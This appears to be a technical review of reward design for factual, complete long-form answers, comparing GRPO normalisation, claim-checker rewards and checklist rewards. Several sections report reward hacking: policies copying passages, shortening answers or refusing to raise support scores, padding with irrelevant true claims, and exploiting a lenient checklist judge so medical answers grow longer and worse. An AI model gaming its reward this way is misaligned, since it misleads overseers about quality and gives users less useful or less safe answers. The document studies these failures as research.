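Much of the recent work on combining rewards concerns GRPO, which usually adds the weighted rewards and computes each answer's advantage from the total. A reward that varies more can then dominate the others. For example, if the standard deviation within a group is 2 for factuality scores and 0.1 for completeness scores, factuality has about 20 times as much influence at equal weights.

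*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that such rewards can dominate despite the intended weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the others. Its method automatically adjusts each reward for its variance, which made training more stable in machine translation and instruction following.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding them:

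$$A=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. A second normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns only one reward and the other still earns neither. Normalising each reward separately gives advantages of ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second, so the larger difference in quality has a larger effect.

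*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captions, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum. This isn't a fault if the weights accurately express the developer's priorities, because two answers with the same total should then count as equally good. Normalising each reward separately also has the drawback of magnifying small differences. If nearly all the answers in a group are fully factual, one error by the factuality model could affect training as much as a large gap in completeness.

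Liu and colleagues tested their method on tool use, mathematics and code rather than long answers. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use tools, its accuracy averaged 32.8% over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO.

Their experiments with weights may matter more for long answers. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier than being correct, so the model learned it first. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

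The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct solutions. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of solutions over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the length weight also had more predictable effects after this change.

Relevance may be a similarly easy reward to earn in long-form question answering, because a policy can raise it by deleting sentences. A developer could therefore reward relevance only in answers that reach a minimum level of completeness. ALaRM uses a similar threshold, but for overall quality. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses separate normalisation for answering questions with a search engine, but whether this helps with paragraph-length explanations is still unknown.

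### Who should set the weights

People who compare whole answers set the balance implicitly. Jahan and colleagues fitted a regression to such choices and estimated a very small weight for factuality. Separate rewards let a developer raise that weight, but the developer then chooses the balance for everyone.

Rame and colleagues argue for choosing the balance after training instead of having researchers and engineers fix it beforehand, because choosing later is more transparent and can serve people with different preferences. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that some users may want concise answers while others want detailed ones.

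Users seem well placed to choose between a short and a long answer about France and the American Revolution, since they know how much background they want. They are less well placed to decide how much weight to give factuality. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more errors in assertive text, so users might prefer a less factual model without realising that it makes more errors. It would be sensible for the developer to set a minimum for factuality and let users choose the level of detail within that limit.

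Neither group should choose the weights from their numerical values alone, because a weight's effect depends on the number of commas, the scale of the reward and how easy the reward is to earn. Training models with a few settings and letting people choose between the resulting answers, shown with their error rates and omissions, would be more informative. People will still disagree, as the experts in the study by Xu and colleagues did.

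## Rewarding checked claims without teaching the model to say less

Wu and colleagues got their factuality scores from workers who compared each sentence with a few supplied passages. Few developers can afford this for open questions, where the evidence could be anywhere on the web, so newer methods use automatic claim checkers such as FActScore and VeriScore. But when such a checker provides the reward, a model penalized for unsupported claims can score higher by making fewer claims.

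Researchers first used automatic checks to choose training pairs for DPO. Tian and colleagues (2023) paired a model's own answers and used FActScore to pick the better one, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). FLAME (2024) ranked answers by their share of supported claims, but only for instructions that call for facts. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, its biographies scored higher on FActScore than the published ones (54.2 against 47.9). The published work claimed no loss of helpfulness, with FLAME winning 51.2% of comparisons with a model that had ordinary preference training, but the retrained model won only 37.7%, although the researchers had to replace some unreleased components.

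### How a model gains by saying less

Suppose a model can make ten claims about a person, with a 95% chance of being right about the first, 90% about the second, and so on down to 50%. If it makes all ten, 72.5% of them will be true on average. If it stops after two, 92.5% will be true on average, but the reader loses about five true claims.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed how far this can go. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions with supplied passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported. These are the results on ASQA:

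| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Text copied from passages | Refusals | Required short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

GRPO nearly maximised the reward with 14-word answers, most of them copied. Penalising copying made the model refuse most questions instead.

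A more accurate checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy. In a separate human-labeled dataset, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to block these shortcuts with a reward that has three terms. Their model answers from memory, and VeriScore checks its claims against web searches. If an answer $y$ to question $x$ contains $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, the reward is

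$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Answers in the wrong format get −1.

The first term is close to precision and discourages false claims. The 1 added to the denominator avoids division by zero and penalises very short answers. An answer with a single claim earns 0.5 if that claim is supported, while an answer with ten claims, all supported, earns 0.91.

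The second term rewards detail. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less, so going from 1 supported claim to 5 raises the reward more than going from 21 to 25.

The third term discourages the model from filling its answers with true but useless claims. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration lawyer and then listing facts about immigration law. For this term, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the answer earns $\mu$ if it is better.

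VeriScore also had to run faster. Checking claims in parallel cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
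|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims here, and the 1 added to the denominator may have helped prevent a drop. But rewarding precision alone did make the answers less relevant. The detail bonus made this worse, because the model added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The relevance term fixed most of the problem and lowered precision by less than two points.

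The main model in the paper sets $\lambda$ to zero, so it has no detail bonus. A developer who wants fuller answers could set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which added about four supported claims and lowered precision by one point.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. They used different language models inside VeriScore for training and evaluation, but both versions would credit a true claim even if it were irrelevant to the question.

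Amatya and colleagues retrained the method with a tenth of the original training and found much smaller gains. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Longer training might have done more, so this doesn't refute the original result. But the shortcut remained, since 36% of the biographies from their version contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

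### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used coarser feedback. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages. It gives 0 if the model finds any, so an answer with one false date gets the same reward as an answer with ten.

A response is penalized only for claims that the retrieved pages contradict. Claims that the pages neither confirm nor contradict carry no penalty, whereas VeriScore would classify them as unsupported. This protects true claims for which the search found no evidence, along with false ones too obscure for any page to contradict.

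They trained Qwen3-8B and compared several methods. The first column of results averages two long-answer benchmarks, and the second averages two short-answer benchmarks. The AlpacaEval column gives win rates corrected for length, and the last column averages ten tests of general skills.

| Training | False or unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
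| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore rankings | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. The model also learned to decline short questions it couldn't answer, and did so for 55% of the questions in one benchmark when the instructions allowed it.

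This selectivity depended on the KL penalty. All-or-nothing scoring strongly encourages short answers, because every claim is another chance to fail. If the checker has a 2% chance of objecting to each claim, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45% of the time. In one test with a KL strength of 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and raising the strength to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training when any skill test fell by more than 10%, so their choice of which version of the model to keep partly explains why its skills were preserved.

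They give several reasons for preferring a coarse signal:

- Partial credit can reward changes of style that make a score rise without making the answer more accurate.
- Splitting answers into claims and retrieving evidence for each one adds noise.
- An answer that admits ignorance gets full reward, which encourages the model to do so when it is unsure.
- Checking the whole answer at once is two to four times as fast.

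The evidence for the first reason is mixed. When they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the model wrote less relevant text, and when they rewarded ratings from 0 to 10, it exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. But turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 also made answers worse, so a binary score isn't enough by itself. Their description of the VeriScore reward doesn't mention a relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar decline in quality without one and reversed it by adding one.

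### A small penalty for bare answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, combined an all-or-nothing factual score with a penalty for saying too little. Their reward for long answers is

$$f(y)=f_{\mathrm{claim}}-0.2\,p_{\mathrm{format}}-0.2\,p_{\mathrm{density}}$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{claim}}$ is 1 if reference documents support every claim and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty $p_{\mathrm{density}}$ is 1 for an answer that suffices without extra detail, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions and 0 for a comprehensive one. A fully supported answer therefore earns 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, depending on how much relevant detail it includes.

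This gives the model little reason to elaborate. If a comprehensive answer has more than a 20% chance of including an unsupported claim and a bare answer has none, the bare answer has the higher expected reward.

The trained models wrote less. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in the version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The numbers of supported claims are estimates based on the published claim counts and accuracies.

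| Benchmark | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On biographies, where the model knew little, it dropped only false or unsupported claims. On LongFact, unsupported claims fell from about 2.3 to 0.4 per answer, which made the answers more accurate, but about three quarters of the claims it dropped were supported.

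The share of biographies with no errors rose from 5% to 44%, but this figure counts refusals as correct, and the model refused about 30% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. A bonus for being more informative than the original model's answer didn't noticeably raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original model's answers for their many false statements. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer raised it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. They also replaced the all-or-nothing factual score with the share of supported claims, which slightly improved claim accuracy, so the coarse signal had no clear advantage, at least in their setting.

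Unlike Binary RAR, their training had no KL penalty and required claims to be supported, not just uncontradicted. Either difference could explain why the model dropped more correct claims.

### Deciding what to claim before answering

Calibration-aware generation, from Luo and colleagues, doesn't use a reward. It teaches a model to judge its own reasoning and leave doubtful parts out of the answer:

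1. The model reasons about a question and answers it. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step gets a "reliable" label if the supported share reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.
2. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening anything that depends on unreliable steps, without adding new information.
3. The model learns by imitation to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.
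4. Smaller models then write their own answers and learn to match a larger trained model's word choices.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. Luo and colleagues then compared the method with both kinds of reinforcement learning. Recall here is the number of supported claims as a percentage of a target, capped at 100%.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
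|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, calibration-aware, steps 1–3 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, calibration-aware, all steps | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
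| Llama-3.1-8B, Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calibration-aware, steps 1–3 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

Calibration-aware generation had the highest precision and F1 on both models. It lowered recall on Qwen3 and raised it on Llama. Qwen3's answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall barely reflects this. The cap on recall may hide some of the lost claims, because an answer with twice the target number of supported claims could lose half of them and still score 100%.

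The comparison with Binary RAR is hard to trust. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that Binary RAR cut the share of false or unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76% to 46%. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, precision on biographies fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. Different prompts and checkers could explain some of the difference, but Binary RAR may have worked much less well in their version. An independent team would have to train all the methods before anyone could rank them with confidence.

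### The same two answers under each reward

A short answer to "Why is the sky blue?" might make three claims, all supported: sunlight contains every colour, air scatters blue light more than red, and the scattered blue light reaches us from all directions. A fuller answer might make twelve claims and also explain red sunsets, but wrongly say that red light has a shorter wavelength than blue.

The table assumes that the relevance judge prefers the fuller answer, but not the short one, to the reference answer, and that the density judge rates the short answer sufficient and the fuller one comprehensive. The last column shows the fuller answer's reward if the checker accepts the false claim.

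| Reward | Short answer | Fuller answer | Fuller answer, error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Precision and relevance ($\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Factual score with density penalty | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

Only the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scores the fuller answer higher despite its error. Even without the relevance term, the fuller answer would score 0.85 against 0.75, because the formula adds 1 to the denominator. That advantage disappears if the short answer has six supported claims instead of three.

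If the model had labelled its reasoning about wavelengths unreliable, calibration-aware generation would train it on the fuller answer without the false claim, instead of choosing between the two answers. The edited answer might also lose true claims from the same reasoning step.

None of these methods checks for specific points the answer should contain, so *From Refuse to Richness* compared rewards for support alone with checklist rewards.

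### When the checker is wrong

A checker can accept false claims or reject true ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatically checked answers, gives a simple formula for the damage. If the checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

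If the checker accepts 20% of incorrect answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, $J$ is 0.75, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly. This assumes that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on how the model words it.

By the same reasoning, finer scoring can help with long answers. Suppose a checker judges claims independently, and an answer passes only if all $n$ claims pass. The difference in pass rate between an answer with no errors and one with a single error is $(1-\rho^-)^{n-1}J$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Rewarding each claim separately would keep the full difference of $J = 0.75$ at any length.

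| Claims in the answer | Lenient checker: 20% wrong acceptances, 5% wrong rejections | Strict checker: 5% wrong acceptances, 20% wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

An all-or-nothing reward therefore needs a checker that rarely rejects true claims. Binary RAR moves toward this by counting only contradictions. Wang and colleagues instead prompt the judge to be extremely strict and to call a sentence unsupported unless it finds an indisputable excerpt.

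Real checkers also make systematic mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit. Scoring smaller pieces of text doesn't prevent this. Pham and colleagues found that an ordinary reward for each supported sentence still led to copying, shorter answers, less informative sentences or refusals in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if the model didn't copy it, it adds information that isn't in the question, and the passages support it. The credit rises with the checker's confidence, so a sentence that barely passes earns almost nothing. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question, instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage.

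Whole-answer advantages hardly separate useful sentences from useless ones. Ordinary GRPO would encourage 75.5% of the well-supported original sentences, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. These percentages exclude sentences that it would neither encourage nor discourage.

Across four models and five datasets, the new method lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported sentences by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the answers about equal to the untrained model's, while the other training methods did worse. But the method needs supplied passages and never rewards a quotation, even when the exact wording would help the reader.

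### Do people agree with the checks?

The best versions of FActScore produced average scores close to those from human ratings but still misjudged many individual facts. That is a problem for rewards assigned within an answer, because they depend on how each fact is judged. Pham and colleagues report that human annotators confirmed that their method reduced errors, which is stronger evidence than a second automatic check.

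Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and evaluated them the same way. Apart from two results on long answers, none was significantly better than the untrained model on any of the four benchmarks. Some training runs were shorter than the originals, so the methods might do better with full training. But changing the source of evidence, the target number of claims or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the methods that produced long answers by 4 to 15 points.

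A developer should have people check a sample of claims before training and another afterwards. The first sample shows how often the automated checker wrongly accepts or rejects a claim. The second shows whether those error rates still hold for the trained model's answers, which may contain more of the claims that the checker wrongly accepts. People should also mark irrelevant claims and list true claims that the model stopped making during training, because precision doesn't measure relevance or omissions.

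## Rewarding completeness with a checklist for each question

Checking or counting the claims in an answer can't show what it leaves out, and what counts as missing depends on the question. An answer about who ruled France in 1830 should name two kings and mention the revolution that year, while an answer about what the atmosphere is made of should name three gases. When a checklist of such points serves as the reward, a judge, usually a language model, marks each point as covered or missing.

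### Who writes the checklist

Physicians wrote the checklists for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. For example, an answer loses points if it lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The score is the sum of the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

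ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions in 75 fields, takes its questions and checklists from survey articles. A checklist item may require the answer to include a comparison, a limitation or an example.

Both sources are too expensive to supply a checklist for every training question, so developers often have language models write them. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues capped each merged list of required and optional points at 25 entries. In a pilot with 75 questions, they found that the lists covered what several other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, put in their answers. This is a weaker test than asking a specialist what the answers should have contained.

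They score coverage as

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

where $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional points appear in the answer. An answer with 4 of 5 required points scores 0.64, however many optional points it includes. One with all the required points and half the optional ones scores 0.90. If the list has no optional points, the highest possible score is 0.80.

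### Five rewards on the same questions

Wang and colleagues then used the checklists as rewards. They trained two models with GRPO: Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document and half were open requests from real chatbot users. For each model, everything stayed the same except the reward:

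- **Support alone** gives 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise.
- **Support and detail** adds small bonuses for the number of supported sentences and for beating the untrained model's answer, an adaptation of the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- **Checklist alone** gives the coverage score $C$.
- **Support and checklist** gives the average of the support and coverage scores.
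- **Mixed** gives 0.5 times support, 0.4 times coverage and 0.1 for beating the untrained model's answer.

Support has to come from the document if there is one, and otherwise from reliable general knowledge.

The first three columns are averages over four benchmarks: FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and biographies written with and without a Wikipedia article. The last two columns cover different kinds of task. CL-bench uses checklists to score how well a model applies a supplied context, and the creative-writing column gives the share of comparisons the model won against a fixed opponent.

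| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Support alone | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Support and detail | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Support and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
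| Checklist alone | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but lowered coverage. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage but lowered the share of fully supported answers. The mixed reward improved both over the untrained model, but its gain in support was less than half the gain from rewarding support alone.

These coverage figures can't be "gated by grounding", as the paper describes them. Gating would give a score of zero to any answer with an unsupported sentence, and only 9.7% of answers are fully supported, so the average couldn't be 0.546. Results in the appendix confirm this. The model trained on the checklist alone had coverage of about 0.90 on biographies written with an article, although only 3% of those answers were fully supported.

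The appendix also shows that rewarding support reduced coverage less than it first appears. About 70% of the fall in coverage comes from biographies written without an article. The untrained model scored 0.39 on these, and every trained model scored below 0.05, including the one trained only to cover more points. A drop this uniform may mean that the untrained model was also tested differently in some other way. On the other three benchmarks, rewarding support alone lowered average coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43. The mixed reward raised it to 0.65 and raised the share of fully supported answers from 0.25 to 0.36.

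Longer answers also explain part of the drop in support under the checklist reward. On FACTS Grounding, the share of fully supported answers fell from 44% to 25%, while the number of factual sentences per answer tripled from about 9.5 to 28. If each sentence fails independently, these figures imply that 92% of sentences were supported before training and 95% after it. Support may therefore have fallen because each answer contained more statements that could fail, rather than because each statement was less reliable.

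The second model gave a similar picture:

| Reward for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Support alone | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Support and detail | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Support and checklist | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
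| Mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Checklist alone | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain because the appendix swaps the results for support alone with those for support and detail, and lists the mixed reward's averages as about 0.45 for support and 0.44 for coverage. Either way, the plain average of support and coverage gave nearly the highest support of any reward and much better coverage than the untrained model. The extra term in the mixed reward helped only on CL-bench and creative writing.

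Wang and colleagues conclude that strict rewards for factual support harm performance on other tasks. The creative-writing results are weak evidence for this, because stories don't need factual support and the judge, GPT-4.1, may give longer texts higher scores. The checklist-trained models may also have had an advantage on CL-bench, because it scores answers with a checklist, as their training did.

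That last problem also affects the coverage column. Language models wrote the checklists for both training and testing, using the same method, and also judged the answers. If the two models that write the checklists tend to include definitions and dates, a policy can learn to supply them, and its coverage will rise on new questions too. A small set of checklists written by specialists would show how much of the gain is real.

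### Would multiplying the scores favour short answers?

A developer could multiply the support score by the coverage score instead of adding them, so that an answer with one unsupported sentence earns nothing. Wang and colleagues advise against this, arguing that an all-or-nothing rule reduces coverage and that adding the scores avoids the problem. However, none of their published results come from a model trained with the multiplied reward.

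Some arithmetic shows when the argument holds. Suppose a short answer is certain to be fully supported but covers only 1 of 5 required points, so $C = 0.16$. A fuller answer has $C = 0.90$ and is fully supported with probability $p$.

| Reward | Short answer | Fuller answer, on average | Fuller answer wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support alone | 1 | $p$ | never |
| Product | 0.16 | $0.90p$ | $p > 0.18$ |
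| Average of the two | 0.58 | $0.45 + 0.5p$ | $p > 0.26$ |
| Checklist alone | 0.16 | 0.90 | always |

The product favors the fuller answer slightly more than the average does. If the short answer has coverage $C_s$ and the fuller one has coverage $C_f$, the threshold is $C_s/C_f$ for the product and $1-(C_f-C_s)$ for the average. The product's threshold is never larger than the average's for any $C_f \geq C_s$.

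The mixed reward is stricter than either in this example. The fuller answer needs $p$ above 0.41 without the comparison bonus, or above 0.21 if it alone earns the bonus.

So a product need not push the policy toward short answers on average, but it works poorly when full support is rare. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt. If each answer has a 5% chance of being fully supported, there is a 66% chance that none of the eight is, and a product then gives them all a score of zero. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, even if one answer covers every point and another covers none. With an average, the first answer would still score higher than the second.

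If the short answer is fully supported less than 74% of the time, the average favours the fuller answer even when that answer is certain to contain an unsupported sentence. The product would favour the fuller answer only if it had some chance of being fully supported. A developer might therefore start with the average and switch to the product once the policy regularly produces fully supported answers, though Wang and colleagues didn't test such a schedule.

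### Learning checklists from preferences

Preferences between whole answers can also help to produce checklists. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write checklists that agree with experts' choices between research reports. A model writes these reports after searching the web, and they are longer than typical answers to ELI5 questions.

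Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided the label. The guidelines recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, so the labeling took roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours in total if the experts followed them. This is a lot of work, but the resulting model can write a checklist for any new question.

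The list-writing model receives only the question and produces about 13 weighted criteria. A separate judge rates both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The list gets +1 if the report that the experts preferred has the higher weighted average, and −1 otherwise. A language model also gives the list up to 4 points for quality, and the list loses a point if its format is invalid.

The table shows how often each method picked the experts' choice on new questions.

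| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| The same general criteria for every report | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the two reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a checklist for the question | 60.8% |
| Trained list-writing model | 65.7% |

The test set has about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. General criteria did no better than guessing, which supports using checklists tailored to each question. The task was hard because Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question.

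They call 71.4% a practical upper bound because two experts agreed that often, and they conclude that their model has closed most of the gap. But the model's task was to match the majority of three experts, not one other expert. If every pair of reports were equally hard to judge, a model that always picked the report most experts would prefer would match the majority 92% of the time. The ceiling falls to 71% only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. The true ceiling is somewhere between the two, so the model may still have a lot of room to improve.

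A checklist can predict preferences without naming the facts that an answer needs. For a report on common network failures, one checklist gives the most weight to describing several types of failure, analysing each one and structuring the report clearly. It mentions DNS problems and address conflicts only as examples, so two reports could satisfy it equally well while covering quite different failures. It does subtract points for technical errors and irrelevant content, which a plain list of required facts would not do. Many different checklists would rank the same pair of answers correctly, so the preference labels only loosely determine what goes on the checklist.

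Lv and colleagues then used the lists to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model built for research tasks. Its score on a benchmark of 100 research questions rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 42.9 after training with general criteria and 43.4 with lists written by GPT-5. The gap is much larger than the difference in agreement with experts would suggest. However, a language model scored the reports on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and whether they followed instructions, and did not check whether they were true.

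### Higher scores and worse answers

When a checklist is used as the reward, the policy may learn to satisfy the judge instead of meeting the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with automatically written checklists. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, judged the answers during training. Three much stronger models graded the same answers with the same checklists, but their grades did not affect the training.

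In medicine, GPT-4o-mini kept marking more criteria as satisfied. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early on and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required statement, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

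A better judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when they used the checklist. Without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without it:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
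| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had become more complete and nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the lists encouraged this. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could go wrong, and criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content.

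The reversal may be exaggerated. The instructions for judging without a checklist told the models to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it probably favored the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the same trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

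*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal using criteria that physicians wrote. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own checklist. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

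Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is to avoid burying the referral in a long text. But length alone doesn't explain the failures, because cutting answers by 42% didn't change their appropriateness.

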